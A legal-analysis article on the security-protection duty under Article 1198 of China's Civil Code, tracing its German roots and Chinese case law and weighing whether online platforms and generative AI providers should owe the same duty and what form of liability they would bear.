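# Article 1198 of China's Civil Code as a basis for duties on AI providers

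## What Article 1198 requires and where the duty came from

Article 1198 of China's Civil Code requires those who run business premises, public places and mass events to take reasonable steps to keep people there safe. Chinese lawyers call this the security-protection duty (安全保障义务). An operator that neglects it must pay compensation, sometimes even when a third party caused the harm. Chinese courts and scholars developed the duty in the years around 2000, borrowing from German case law. The present wording comes from the Civil Code (*中华人民共和国民法典*, 2020), which the National People's Congress adopted on 28 May 2020 and which took effect on 1 January 2021.

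Some Chinese scholars compare generative AI providers to the hotels and shops covered by Article 1198. In their view, a provider also opens a service to the public, earns money from it and can do more than its users to control the dangers. If the comparison holds, the provider would be liable for harm it carelessly failed to prevent, including harm that a user does with the system's help.

### Who owes the duty, and what counts as breach

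The first paragraph of Article 1198 places the duty on the operators and managers of hotels, shopping centres, banks, stations, airports, sports venues, places of entertainment, and similar business premises and public places, and on the organisers of mass events. *《民法典》第1198条(安全保障义务)评注* (Wang Lei, 2025), a commentary on the article, treats these as the only parties who owe the duty, which other scholars dispute. The article protects "others", so a victim does not need a ticket or contract.

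Article 1198 requires reasonable care, not a guarantee that nobody will get hurt. It does not specify how much care is reasonable, and Wang Lei doubts that any uniform standard is possible. Wang's earlier paper, *安全保障義務的解釋論展開*, draws five considerations from Chinese judgments: the seriousness of the danger, the operator's ability to control it, whether the activity makes a profit, whether the person at risk needs special protection, and what precautions would cost.

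Ski resort cases show how judges apply such an open standard. Wang Kunyu (2024), in *《民法典》视野下滑雪场的安全保障义务研究*, analysed 504 judgments. The most common breach was unsafe or substandard facilities (186 cases), followed by poor monitoring of the slopes (156), missing warnings (94), poor rescue work (54) and operating without a licence (26). Courts held the resort liable in 429 cases (85.1%), but they disagreed on what was enough to meet the duty. A court in Changchun accepted signs and recorded announcements in the resort's hall, while a court in Gansu found notices in the ticket hall insufficient and expected staff in the skiing area to give reminders and guidance.

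Liability under Article 1198 depends on fault, which the victim ordinarily has to prove. But Wang Kunyu found that some courts presumed a resort was at fault when it could not produce evidence of its precautions. The argument for easing the victim's burden of proof is that the resort has the camera footage and rescue records.

The second paragraph of the article covers harm caused by a third party, such as a robbery in a hotel or an assault in a bar. The third party is liable. An operator that neglected its duty bears "corresponding supplementary liability" (相应的补充责任), which means it must pay part or all of what the wrongdoer does not pay. It may then recover that money from the wrongdoer (recourse). Wang Lei thinks an operator must guard against deliberate attacks only if opening to the public raised the real risk of them.

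### The German origin

Most legal systems are reluctant to hold people liable for doing nothing. A duty to act restricts freedom more than a ban on dangerous conduct does, because it requires one particular action rather than ruling some out. It is also hard to decide who is liable when, for example, a child drowns in front of a crowd. In *安全保障义务与不作为侵权*, a study of the Chinese duty and its German model, Feng Jue (2009) explains that for these reasons older German doctrine recognized a duty to act only when it arose from statute, contract or the defendant's own earlier dangerous conduct.

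German judges then widened the third of these grounds. Ni Nan and Ding Yuan (2025), in *电商平台经营者违反安全保障义务的“相应责任”解构*, trace this through three early twentieth-century decisions. In the dead tree case, a rotten tree beside a public road fell and damaged a neighbouring building. In the case of the unsalted path, a pedestrian slipped on steps that a town had left icy. In the veterinarian's case, a butcher caught anthrax while slaughtering a sick animal, after the vet in charge had failed to take proper precautions. This last decision extended the duty from land and roads to professional practice.

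The duty of safety in social dealings (*Verkehrspflicht*, 交往安全义务) developed from such cases. According to Feng, anyone who creates or maintains a source of danger within their own sphere of responsibility must protect others from it by taking the precautions that are necessary and can fairly be expected. The German duty is much broader than Article 1198 because it applies wherever the danger is, not only in venues such as hotels and stadiums.

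### The Galaxy Hotel case

Chinese writers usually trace the practical need for such a duty to a killing in Shanghai. The fullest account is in *宾馆对住客的保护义务* (2001) by Liu Yanhao, an assistant judge at the court that heard the appeal. On 23 August 1998, Wang Han checked into the Galaxy Hotel at about 2:40 in the afternoon. Two hours later, Tong Ruibao killed him in his room and took more than 23,000 yuan in cash and a watch. Tong had been in the building since about two o'clock and had ridden the lifts up and down seven times. Nobody at the hotel registered him as a visitor or paid attention to his movements.

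Wang's parents sued under tort, contract and consumer law, claiming 798,860 yuan for economic loss and 500,000 yuan for mental suffering. The trial court awarded 80,000 yuan, on the contract claim only, and the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld the award on 17 January 2001. The Supreme People's Court published the case in issue 2 of its 2001 Gazette.

On the contract claim, the court reasoned that a paying guest and a hotel have a contract for lodging and services, and that good faith adds an unwritten duty to protect the guest. The Galaxy had also promised round-the-clock security patrols to ensure guests' personal safety, which turned that duty into a main obligation. Its cameras and guards failed to stop a man who had behaved oddly for hours, so it had broken the contract. The appeal court held that damages should be lower because the guest had been slightly careless in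 not making full use of the door's peephole and chain. How the judges arrived at 80,000 yuan is unclear. Zhang Xinbao and Tang Qinglin (2003), in *经营者对服务场所的安全保障义务*, cited the figure as an example of a fair result reached without persuasive reasons.

The parents' tort claim failed entirely. Both courts thought that the killer was responsible for the death and that the hotel's lapses had not caused it in law. Liu defended this conclusion on the ground that the hotel had broken only a promise, not a general duty imposed by law, so its inaction was not unlawful and could not count as a cause in tort. This defence is weak because, as Feng objects, conduct need not be unlawful to be a cause, and it is hard to see why the same inaction should count as a cause of the death in contract but not in tort.

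Feng's own explanation, that the duty solved a problem of causation, is more convincing. Chinese judges could already find plenty of duties to act in contract, consumer law and good faith. But when a criminal had come between the careless business and the victim, they assumed that the crime broke the chain of causation. A security-protection duty removes this difficulty because it requires the business to guard people against attacks by others, so the attack cannot be a reason for saying that the breach had no effect. The victim must still show that proper precautions would have helped, but Wang Lei favours a generous test, under which causation stands unless one can rule out that the missing measures would have made the harm less likely.

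### From judicial interpretation to Civil Code

Zhang and Tang had already argued that the duty was statutory and that liability for breaching it was normally in tort. The Supreme People's Court (2003) took the same approach in an interpretation on compensation for personal injury, adopted on 4 December 2003 and applied from 1 May 2004. Article 6 made people engaged in business or other social activities liable in tort if they were careless, and created the supplementary liability described above for harm by third parties. In those cases, the operator was liable only to the extent that it could have prevented or stopped the harm, and it could seek recourse after paying.

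In a case from the months before the interpretation took effect, a bank in Kunming faced a claim after a robbery on its premises. The courts in Yunnan had no special article to apply, but the general fault clause of the old civil law was evidently enough. According to the Gazette's summary, which Feng quotes, the bank was liable under that clause in proportion to its fault.

The duty first entered a statute as Article 37 of the Tort Liability Law of 2009. That article covered a narrower group, the managers of public places and the organisers of mass events. It also replaced the 2003 wording about harm that the operator could have prevented with the word "corresponding" (相应的), and omitted recourse. Article 1198 of the Code restored recourse, added the operators of business premises to the duty-bearers, and added airports and sports venues to the list of examples. It kept the word "corresponding"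 but still did not define it.

### How supplementary liability works

Suppose a guest is attacked at a hotel and sues both the attacker and the hotel. The court first determines the whole loss, for which the attacker is liable. The hotel owes nothing unless it breached its duty, in which case the court sets a share that reflects the hotel's fault and its contribution to the harm. The hotel pays only when the attacker cannot, and Wang Lei argues that this order of payment applies at enforcement, not at trial. The victim can therefore obtain one judgment against both, but the bailiffs must go to the attacker first.

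Wang Lei argues that a careless hotel should have to pay only after the attacker because it merely failed to interrupt the attack, and its inaction alone would have hurt nobody. On this view, supplementary liability suits cases where the operator was only slightly negligent and contributed only indirectly, which is why the law limits both when the operator pays and how much. Where the failure was more than a secondary, indirect cause, Wang Lei's earlier article would have the operator pay a proportionate share straight away.

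The limit in amount is the main difficulty, because nobody has settled which amount the share is a percentage of. Suppose the loss is 100,000 yuan and a hotel's share is 30%. If the attacker can pay only 40,000, the shortfall is 60,000.

- If the share applies to the whole loss, the hotel owes up to 30,000 yuan. The shortfall exceeds that, so it pays the full 30,000 and the victim ends up with 70,000.
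- If the share applies to the shortfall, the hotel pays 30% of 60,000, which is 18,000 yuan. The victim ends up with 58,000.

Let *L* be the loss, *P* what the attacker pays and *s* the hotel's share. If the share is of the whole loss, the hotel pays the smaller of *sL* and *L* − *P*. If it is a share of what the attacker leaves unpaid, the hotel pays *s*(*L* − *P*). Courts have made both kinds of order. In a ski collision that Wang Kunyu describes, the trial court made the resort liable "within 30%", which most naturally means 30% of the whole loss. Ni and Ding report a Shenzhen judgment ordering a transport platform to pay half of whatever the driver could not. The 2003 wording supports using the whole loss, since the portion of the harm a hotel could have prevented does not depend on how rich the attacker is.

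Under the plain words of Article 1198, the hotel has recourse against the attacker for whatever it paid, either 30,000 or 18,000 yuan. In practice this claim is often worth little, since the hotel paid only because the attacker had run out of money. Zhang Changqing and Fang Yunwei (2023) argue in *论安保义务人追偿权的理论基础及行使范围* that the hotel should instead cover the entire shortfall and recover only what exceeds its own share. On the same figures, if its share is calculated on the whole loss, the hotel would pay 60,000 yuan and could reclaim 30,000.

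Critics object to this arrangement. If the attacker can pay in full, or the hotel recovers everything it paid, the hotel bears no cost even though it was at fault. Ni and Ding think this violates the principle that people answer for their own wrongs. A 2024 critique, *安全保障义务人侵权补充责任的理论反思*, argues that supplementary liability leads to inconsistent judgments and orders that are hard to enforce, and proposes applying the proportionate shares of Article 1172 instead. The hotel in the example would then owe 30,000 yuan at once, whatever the attacker could afford. The appeal court in the ski collision similarly replaced the resort's supplementary liability with a direct 15% share, to spare the parties further litigation. Wang Kunyu doubts that convenience can override the text of the Code, which is clear enough on this point.

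The order also depends on knowing who the wrongdoer is. When an object is thrown from a tall building, the culprit often remains unknown. For these cases, Cheng Xiao (2025) argues in *高空抛坠物致害中建筑物管理人违反安全保障义务的侵权责任* that a careless building manager should pay its own fault-based share first, and the occupants who might have thrown the object should contribute to the rest.

### The neighbouring rules

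Fault liability is the default in Chinese tort law. Under Article 1165(1), anyone who wrongfully harms another person through fault must compensate them. The victim has to show an infringement of a protected right or interest, damage, fault and a causal link. Courts can presume fault, or impose liability without fault, only under a specific legal provision. Wang Lei classes Article 1198 as a special rule under Article 1165(1), so the two have the same foundation, and a defendant not covered by Article 1198 may still be liable under the general rule.

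The same foundation supports claims for damages over wrongs committed online. Li Yiyi (2025), in *《民法典》第1194条(网络侵权的一般规定)评注*, reads Article 1194, the opening provision on such wrongs, together with Article 1165, and fault remains one of the requirements. Articles 1195 to 1197 then deal with a service whose user commits the wrong:

- Under the notice rule, a victim sends the service a notice with preliminary evidence. The service must pass it on to the user and promptly take necessary measures; if it does not, it is liable jointly and severally with the user for the additional harm. Wang Ying (2025), in *《民法典》第1195条(“通知—删除”规则)评注*, stresses that these measures go beyond deleting, blocking and disconnecting links. Article 1196 lets the user reply with a declaration that there was no infringement.
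- Under the knowledge rule of Article 1197, a service that knew or should have known of the wrong and did nothing is jointly and severally liable with the user, even if no notice ever arrived.

Joint and several liability is harsher on the service than supplementary liability because the victim may demand that the service alone pay the whole sum for which it and the user are both liable, without pursuing the user first.

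Product liability, in Articles 1202 and following, does not depend on the producer's fault. The victim must prove that the product had a defect, broadly an unreasonable danger to people or property, and that the defect caused the damage. The victim may sue either the producer or the seller, who then settle between themselves which was responsible for the defect. A producer has a few narrow defenses, including that science could not have revealed the defect when the product went on sale.

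## How the duty was extended from buildings to online platforms

Article 1198 lists hotels, banks, stadiums and other places that people physically enter, but not websites or apps. When the legislature adopted the Civil Code in 2020, Chinese scholars had argued for at least eight years that online services should owe the same duty, and a separate statute already imposed it on e-commerce platforms.

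### Does the list include websites?

Ni and Ding agree with what they describe as the mainstream view, that e-commerce platforms owe the security-protection duty. They cite articles by Liu Wenjie (2012), Chen Fang (2014) and Wang Siyuan (2017) for the idea that the duty should not depend on the medium. They argue that the reasons for imposing the duty on a hotel also apply to a platform. Its operator sets up the place where people do business, profits from running it and has a good deal of control over it, and consumers reasonably trust that they will not come to harm there. They add that online buyers cannot deal with the seller face to face, which makes it harder to check what they are getting.

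This comparison is weakest on control, because a hotel can station a guard in the corridor, while a ride-hailing company has nobody in the car except the driver and the passenger. The company can, however, check a driver's licence and suspend a driver after a complaint. The comparison therefore supports a duty to take precautions like these, which is narrower than a hotel's duty.

Ni and Ding also see a trend in legislation, with versions of the duty appearing in the consumer protection, food safety and advertising laws, and then in the E-Commerce Law of 2018. But if the legislature passes a special provision whenever it wants to bind platforms, the general article presumably does not bind them already. The legislature also did not add online services when it expanded the list of places for the Civil Code, two years after the E-Commerce Law.

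Wang Lei reads Article 1198's list of duty-bearers as closed. On this view, the legislature placed a special requirement on particular people, and courts may not add others. Wang Lei is discussing duty-bearers in general, but this reading makes it hard to apply the article to websites.

Article 9 of the E-Commerce Law gives some support to the argument that a website is a kind of business premises. It defines platform operators partly as providers of "online business premises" (网络经营场所), using the same Chinese word for premises as Article 1198. But the drafters of the E-Commerce Law evidently felt a need to add "online", a word that Article 1198 does not use.

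Another answer is that a court could extend the duty by analogy, accepting that platforms are not on the list but treating them like the operators who are, because the reasons for the duty apply equally. Cheng Xiao similarly suggests applying the second paragraph of Article 1198, directly or by analogy, to careless building managers when objects are thrown from tall buildings. That is a smaller step, because Article 1254 already requires building managers to take precautions, so a court needs to take only the rule about who pays from Article 1198. For a platform that no statute covers, the court would have to take the duty itself from Article 1198, which a closed list is meant to prevent.

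General fault liability is a more promising basis. Even on Wang Lei's reading, a business outside Article 1198's list can still be liable under Article 1165(1). A court could ask whether a reasonable platform would have acted, taking into account profit, control and reliance.

This route is harder for the victim, who would first have to persuade the court that the platform had a duty to act. There would also be no obvious basis for supplementary liability, because the second paragraph of Article 1198 applies only to the operators named in the first. If a third party caused the harm, the court would probably have to apply the Code's general rules for several wrongdoers, or the knowledge rule if the third party was a user of the service.

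### The rooftopper case

In 2019, the Beijing Internet Court considered whether the duty extended to online platforms, in a case over the death of Wu Yongning, a 26-year-old who filmed himself climbing skyscrapers without safety equipment. He had more than a million followers and had posted almost 300 videos, according to Yan, in *China live-streaming app ‘partly responsible’ in death of rooftopper Wu Yongning*. In November 2017, he fell from a 62-storey tower in Changsha during a live stream on a platform called Huajiao. His family said the stunt carried a prize of 100,000 yuan, though it is unclear who offered it. His mother, He Xiaofei, sued the company that runs Huajiao for 60,000 yuan and an apology.

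Xu Wei (2019), *Dead Rooftopper's Mother Wins China Court Battle Over Video Platform's Duties*, reports Huajiao's defence that it only provided storage space for uploads and that nothing in the videos was illegal. This defence would make sense under the notice and knowledge rules, which deal with users who wrong other people, because Wu Yongning's videos had wronged nobody. But it did not address his mother's complaint that the company knew the stunts were dangerous, cared only about profit and never warned him.

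In May 2019, the court ordered the company to pay 30,000 yuan. Ni and Ding explain that the court presumed Huajiao had neglected its security-protection duty because it had not given safety warnings or taken similar measures. The court then inferred negligence from that neglect, without looking into anyone's state of mind. According to Xu Wei, the court also relied on Huajiao's profit from the videos. The company appealed, and the Beijing No. 4 Intermediate People's Court upheld the award in November.

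The point about warnings does not explain causation very convincingly. Yan reports that the appeal court held Wu mainly responsible because he was apparently aware of the danger. A warning is of little use to someone who already knows the risk. Zuo, in *Family of Chinese rooftopper Wu Yongning, who was killed in fall*, reported that the first court held Huajiao partly responsible because it had encouraged Wu's dangerous acts. That better explains how the company contributed to his death, but it also makes the case less useful to supporters of extending the duty, because a court can hold a company liable for encouraging a stunt without finding that it had a special duty to act.

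The award was half of what the mother had asked for, but the first court called Huajiao's share of the responsibility "minor".

How far the case supports extending Article 1198 depends on which provision the courts applied, and Ni and Ding do not identify it. The courts cannot have applied Article 1198 itself, which took effect in 2021. They are also unlikely to have applied the E-Commerce Law, because it took effect after Wu's death and its Article 2 excludes services that provide audio and video programmes.

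The courts in the Huajiao case may have stretched "public places" in Article 37 of the Tort Liability Law, the predecessor of Article 1198, to include a streaming platform. If so, the judgments directly support extending the duty to platforms. But the courts may instead have used the general fault clause, in which case the judgments show only that a platform can be at fault for failing to act, which Wang Lei could accept. Ni and Ding use the vocabulary of the security-protection duty to describe the case, which suggests Article 37. However, they label it an online tort dispute, but label a case about an amusement ride a dispute over breach of the security-protection duty. The Huajiao case is therefore safer to cite for a duty to take precautions online than for any view about the source of that duty.

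### Article 38(2) of the E-Commerce Law

The legislature had already imposed the duty on e-commerce platforms in Article 38 of the E-Commerce Law. Article 38(1) makes a platform jointly and severally liable with a merchant if the platform knew or should have known that the merchant was violating consumers' rights and did not take the necessary measures. Under Article 38(2), which covers goods and services that affect consumers' life and health, a platform bears "corresponding liability" (相应的责任) if a consumer is harmed because the platform failed to check the merchant's qualifications or neglected its security-protection duty.

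Ni and Ding distinguish the duty to check a merchant's qualifications from the security-protection duty. Checking whether a company that runs an amusement ride has a licence falls under the first, while checking whether the ride is safe falls under the second.

The test for whether a platform has met the duty would start with the specific obligations in e-commerce legislation, such as verifying and updating merchants' details, keeping records and acting against improper goods. The platform must also do what a reasonable person would do in its position, and more if the consumer is a child. Liability still depends on the platform's fault, because no statute makes it strict or presumes fault.

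The phrase "corresponding liability" entered the E-Commerce Law very late. According to NPC Observer's *E-Commerce Law of the People’s Republic of China*, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress considered the bill four times between December 2016 and August 2018. Ni and Ding contradict themselves about the drafts, writing in one passage that the third draft replaced joint liability with supplementary liability and in another that the fourth draft did.

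The change almost certainly came in the fourth draft. The legislative report that Ni and Ding cite for it dates from 27 August 2018, the day the fourth draft reached the Standing Committee. Caixin Global's *Chinese Legislators Worry New E-Commerce Law Could Hurt Consumer Safety* (2018) also attributed the change to the fourth draft and reported that it followed a period of public and industry comment.

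The new wording came three days after a driver for Didi's Hitch ride-sharing service raped and killed a passenger in Zhejiang. Didi had failed to act on a complaint made about him the day before the attack. Xu Xianming, a member of the Standing Committee, called the wording a "regression" and said that consumers would be able to sue only the merchant. This probably overstated the problem, because supplementary liability does not stop a consumer from suing both the merchant and the platform if the order of payment matters only at enforcement, as Wang Lei argues for Article 1198.

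Cao (2018), in *E-commerce draft weighs platforms' liability*, reported that on 30 August critics were still calling for a stronger clause, partly to keep platforms from becoming too powerful. The Standing Committee adopted the law the next day by 167 votes to 3. The final text made the platform's liability neither joint nor supplementary, so the drafting history does little to support either reading.

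### How courts have read "corresponding liability"

Ni and Ding collect judgments that reach four different results. These four all have case numbers from 2020:

| Court | Dispute | What the platform had to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | A driver working through the platform injured a passenger | 50% of whatever the driver could not pay (supplementary liability) |
| Harbin | An unlicensed company's amusement ride injured a customer | 30% of the loss, as its own share |
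| Changsha | Traffic accident | Joint and several liability with the other defendant |
| Yingkou | Harm connected with a homestay booked through a travel app | Joint and several liability for 196,148.93 of 280,212.75 yuan |

The Yingkou figure is exactly 70% of the loss, and the order covered two platforms.

Ni and Ding reject the first three approaches. They consider full joint and several liability too harsh on a platform whose carelessness caused only part of the harm. Supplementary liability makes the consumer wait and may leave a careless platform paying nothing.

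Ni and Ding object to separate shares because a merchant who deliberately caused all the harm would then be liable for only part of it. They also think that deliberate and careless wrongs are too different in kind for a court to compare. Wu Yue's 2024 critique favours the proportionate shares of Article 1172 even where the third party acted on purpose, because a court that sets each share by fault and causal contribution has already taken the wrongdoer's intention into account. Wu Yue's argument is stronger, because Ni and Ding's own solution also requires a court to put a percentage on the platform's contribution.

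### Joint liability for part of the loss

Ni and Ding propose proportionate joint and several liability (比例连带责任), which resembles the Yingkou order. The merchant is liable for the whole loss, and the platform is jointly liable with the merchant for the part its carelessness contributed to.

In their main example, the merchant's conduct was enough to cause all of the harm and the platform contributed 20%. If the loss is 100,000 yuan, the consumer can claim up to 100,000 from the merchant or up to 20,000 from the platform, in either order, but cannot collect more than 100,000 in total. The merchant and the platform split the overlapping 20,000 equally, so the merchant bears 90,000 and the platform 10,000. Whichever of them paid the overlapping 20,000 can recover 10,000 from the other.

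If the merchant is bankrupt, the consumer still recovers only 20,000 yuan from the platform, the same amount as under separate shares or under supplementary liability at 20%. The consumer could recover the other 80,000 only under full joint and several liability. The consumer's main gains are faster recovery than under supplementary liability and, unlike under separate shares, the right to claim the whole loss from a solvent merchant.

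The proposal has a weak legal basis. Under Article 178 of the Civil Code, joint and several liability must come from a legal provision or an agreement. Ni and Ding use this requirement to reject full joint liability, since "corresponding" does not mean "joint". Yet they defend their own version, joint liability for part of a loss, by arguing that the legal basis need not be an express clause and that courts inevitably reason by analogy. If that argument can justify joint liability for 20% of a loss, it is hard to see why it could not justify joint liability for the whole loss.

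They also point to Guiding Case 83, in which a court made the shopping platform Tmall jointly liable for 50,000 of 150,000 yuan. But the case was a patent dispute, and the Supreme People's Court issued it as a guiding case in 2017, before the E-Commerce Law existed. It shows that courts can order joint liability for part of a sum, but not that "corresponding liability" means partial joint liability.

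Ni and Ding also do not explain why a careless platform and a deliberate wrongdoer should split the overlap equally. When there are more than two defendants, they instead divide each one's percentage by the total of all the percentages. In their example, a merchant is liable for 100%, one platform for 25% and another for 15%, which makes 140%. The second platform's carelessness therefore raises the first platform's final share from the 12.5% it would bear under the equal split to 25/140, or about 17.9%.

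Which reading is correct may matter less in practice than the amount of scholarship on it suggests. Xiao Feng (2022), in *信息利益视野下电商平台消费者保护责任立法的完善*, found that consumers rarely obtained compensation in the decided cases, even though the rules for platforms are strict on paper.

The market regulator and the Ministry of Commerce have since drafted amendments to the E-Commerce Law, published for comment in July 2026, which leave Article 38 unchanged. The drafters were willing to impose joint and several liability elsewhere, in a new clause on platforms that outsource their obligations. For breaches of Article 38, they propose heavier fines instead. The maximum in serious cases would rise from 2 million to 5 million yuan, and in the gravest cases regulators could fine a platform up to 5% of its previous year's turnover.

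## The argument that AI providers owe the same duty

The case for a security-protection duty on generative AI providers rests on scholarship rather than on a provision like Article 38(2) of the E-Commerce Law. Law professor Yang Xianbin makes the main proposal in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* (2024).

### Yang Xianbin's proposal

A system such as ChatGPT is not a person in civil law and cannot be liable, so Yang holds the provider liable for the harm the system causes. Yang argues that the provider has a security-protection duty, which includes reviewing content, because it both produces content and manages a platform that other people use.

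A provider that breaches the duty normally bears "corresponding supplementary liability" and can seek reimbursement from the direct wrongdoer. If it knew or should have known of the wrong, it is jointly and severally liable, and Yang would also allow punitive damages.

Yang would deny the provider recourse in one situation, where the system generated unlawful content from unlawful sources or input and a user then spread it, harming a third party. Yang reasons that the provider failed in a double duty of review, presumably covering what goes into the system and what comes out.

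Yang also proposes limits on liability. Safe harbour rules would protect providers in some types of case, courts would sometimes accept fair use as a defence to copyright claims, and providers would have a limited exemption for reasonable use of personal information.

Yang does not name Article 1198 in the abstract that sets out this scheme. But the phrase "corresponding supplementary liability" appears in that article's second paragraph, which also grants recourse, and Yang's rule about knowledge matches Article 1197. Yang therefore borrows the remedy as well as the name of the duty. The abstract leaves open whether courts should apply Article 1198 directly or by analogy. Courts could do neither if the provision's list of duty-bearers is closed, as Wang Lei argues.

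The provider's two roles also point to different kinds of liability. Supplementary liability suits the manager of a place where somebody else does the harm. A company that produced the harmful content looks more like a direct wrongdoer, who would ordinarily pay first. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone without any user intending it, there is no other wrongdoer to pay before the provider. *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构* starts from a similar view of the provider, as technically neutral but involved in generating content, and concludes that the provider's liability should be based on ordinary fault.

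Punitive damages are the least secure part of the scheme. Article 179 of the Civil Code allows them only where a specific legal provision does, and the provision for intellectual property, Article 1185, requires the infringement to be intentional and serious. A provider that should have known about an infringement but didn't was careless, so its conduct does not meet the requirement of intent.

### What the proposal would mean in the Beijing image case

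A Beijing Internet Court judgment, described in Cheng Xiao's *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026), shows the kind of harm Yang has in mind. The defendant, Sun, used an AI program to turn the profile portrait of another member of a photography chat group into an anime-style picture with bare breasts, and posted it in the group. After the victim objected several times, Sun made more such pictures, this time also with a deformed body, and sent them to the victim privately.

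According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, members of the group could recognise the victim and made vulgar comments. The court held that Sun had infringed the victim's image and reputation rights. It called the software a tool and stressed that Sun had decided to make and post the picture. The case therefore does not settle whether the software's provider is liable, though calling the software a tool does little to support the argument that the provider is.

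Suppose the victim had also sued the provider over a loss of 50,000 yuan, and Sun could pay only 10,000. Suppose also that the provider had carelessly failed to install a filter against sexualised pictures of real people, and that the court set the provider's share at 40% of the whole loss, or 20,000 yuan.

| | Supplementary liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Sun pays | 10,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan |
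| The provider pays | 20,000 yuan | 40,000 yuan |
| The victim receives | 30,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan |

Under joint and several liability, the victim could instead collect all 50,000 yuan from the provider, which could then recover Sun's 10,000. The provider would still lose 40,000 yuan, because it bears the risk that Sun cannot pay. If Sun could pay everything, a careless provider would pay nothing under supplementary liability but would still bear its own 20,000 yuan under joint liability.

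After paying 20,000 yuan under supplementary liability, the provider could ordinarily recover it from Sun if Sun later had the money. Yang's exception would probably prevent this, since Sun entered a portrait without permission, the resulting image was unlawful, and Sun spread it.

The choice between the two columns depends on whether the provider should have known what Sun was doing, which is hard to separate from whether it breached its duty. As Cheng Xiao notes, China's rules on deep synthesis, which covers AI-made and AI-altered media, already require providers to check users' inputs and the results, by technical means or by hand. A provider that skips the check breaches its duty, and arguably it also should have known what the check would have revealed. On that reasoning, most failures to review content would bring joint liability, and supplementary liability would be the exception.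 A court could avoid this result by requiring that the provider knew of a particular user's wrong, for instance from a victim's complaint.

The law professor Xu Wei would reduce the provider's damages much further. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025), Xu argues that a provider should not pay for downstream harm, meaning harm caused by what happens to the content after the system generates it. Most of the loss in the example comes from Sun's post to the group, so the provider would owe little or nothing. Xu adds that damages should be low anyway, because the provider is only negligent and an exchange between a user and a machine usually reaches few people.

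A court could not easily combine Xu's limit with a security-protection duty, because the duty exists to make a business guard against what other people do.

### Who else uses the duty for AI

In *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) write that most scholars who favour a security-protection duty for providers base it on control over a source of danger. They cite Yang and two other articles from 2024, by Gao Yang and Hu Qiaoli, but three articles are not much evidence of a majority. The reasoning Liu and Ma describe comes from the broader German duty of safety in social dealings, not from Article 1198.

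Gao's article uses a more general term, "duty of care" (注意义务), for a provider's duty to review content. Gao also seems to favor a limited duty. Liu and Ma cite Gao's point that making providers screen all output for harmful content would be technically difficult and economically irrational. Cheng Xiao cites Gao's observation that providers of general-purpose AI have less control over content than traditional content providers, partly because the system needs a user's prompt.

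Other authors use the name of the duty without relying on Article 1198. *人工智能生成内容标识制度的逻辑更新与制度优化* (2024), on labelling AI-generated content, proposes a "content security-protection duty" (内容安全保障义务) under which developers and providers would have to correct false information. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, want a stricter 安全保障义务 for companies that offer companion chatbots. But they use the same term for the obligations that New York law places on such companies, so they evidently do not mean Article 1198. Because the Chinese term can describe almost any obligation to keep people safe, a search for it will overstate the support for Yang's argument.

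### The same German doctrine applied to users

Liu and Ma use the German doctrine mainly to argue that users of generative AI owe duties too. They divide the duty of safety in social dealings into a duty to control a source of danger, which scholars apply to providers, and a duty to protect third parties' interests, which Liu and Ma apply to users.

Liu and Ma trace the second duty to the veterinarian's case and to a case about a Hamburg haulage company. The company had sent out a wagon with only one driver, so the goods could be stolen whenever he stepped away. In both cases, someone acting in a professional capacity failed to control a foreseeable risk. They add that the duty should fall on whoever is objectively best able to control the risk, not on someone who could prevent the harm only at disproportionate cost.

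This reasoning works well for a company that uses AI in its business, since it can install filters and set up a review process. It works less well for a private individual, who does not act in a professional capacity as a vet or haulier does. Liu and Ma include individuals because ordinary users cause much of the harm and excluding them would be unfair to victims. They also point to Article 1019 of the Civil Code, which forbids forging another person's likeness with information technology. For Sun, that article would have been enough without any German doctrine.

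Liu and Ma then derive two duties for all users:

- Users should label deepfakes clearly. The test is whether an ordinary social media user, glancing at the content, might think it real. Users must also label other AI-generated content when they upload it to a platform, which Chinese labelling rules already require.
- Users should check results before using them, with the care of a reasonable person of their age and occupation. They have to look only for clearly unlawful, discriminatory or false content that they could foresee, or for problems the provider has warned them about.

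The checking duty therefore depends on the provider, because users can foresee a system's mistakes only if someone has explained its limits. Labelling would not have helped much in the Beijing case, because the chat group could already tell that an anime drawing was not a photograph. Liu and Ma also accept that a labelled sexual deepfake still hurts its victim.

They also think heavier duties on providers would do little to stop deliberate misuse, since people who make harmful deepfakes usually know they are breaking the law. Such duties would do little to change these users' motives, but a filter can still stop a determined user.

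### How closely a provider resembles a hotel

In some respects, a provider has more control than a hotel. It chooses the training data, sets the rules for labelling it and designs the model. Cheng Xiao argues that these choices give the provider real control over the output. The provider can also refuse a request before anyone is hurt. But it sets the probabilities of different outputs in advance and does not approve each answer. Once a user has saved a picture, the provider cannot retrieve it.

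Companies also differ in how much control they have. Dong and Wang distinguish businesses that offer a service to the public from those that supply the underlying model, which may not know what their customers are building. They would hold a supplier responsible for a customer's use only if it knew or should have known of the danger and kept supplying the model without reasonable restrictions. So the comparison with a hotel suits a company that runs an app better than one that sells access to a model through a programming interface, though the Interim Measures call both providers.

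The simpler argument, from profit, is that a company that runs a companion app earns more when users stay longer and buy extra features, much as a bar does. Many AI services are free, which Liu and Ma mention as a reason not to ask too much of users. The comparison still holds, because Article 1198 also covers public places that make no money.

The reliance argument fits users better than outsiders. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may trust the provider much as a guest trusts a hotel, but the victim in the Beijing case had no such relationship with the provider. Article 1198 protects people without a ticket or contract, though the typical victim has at least entered the premises. Harm from an image generator is more like the harm in the German case, where a rotten tree damaged a neighbouring building. The German duty can protect such outsiders, but this supports a broader duty than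 Article 1198 contains.

When a user deliberately causes the harm, the comparison holds only in part. Offering the public a tool that undresses people in photographs surely raises the real risk of attacks that Wang Lei's test requires. But the case for supplementary liability rests on the operator having only failed to stop the attacker, whereas an image generator makes the harmful picture. The provider contributes more directly than a hotel does, so letting it pay last is harder to justify.

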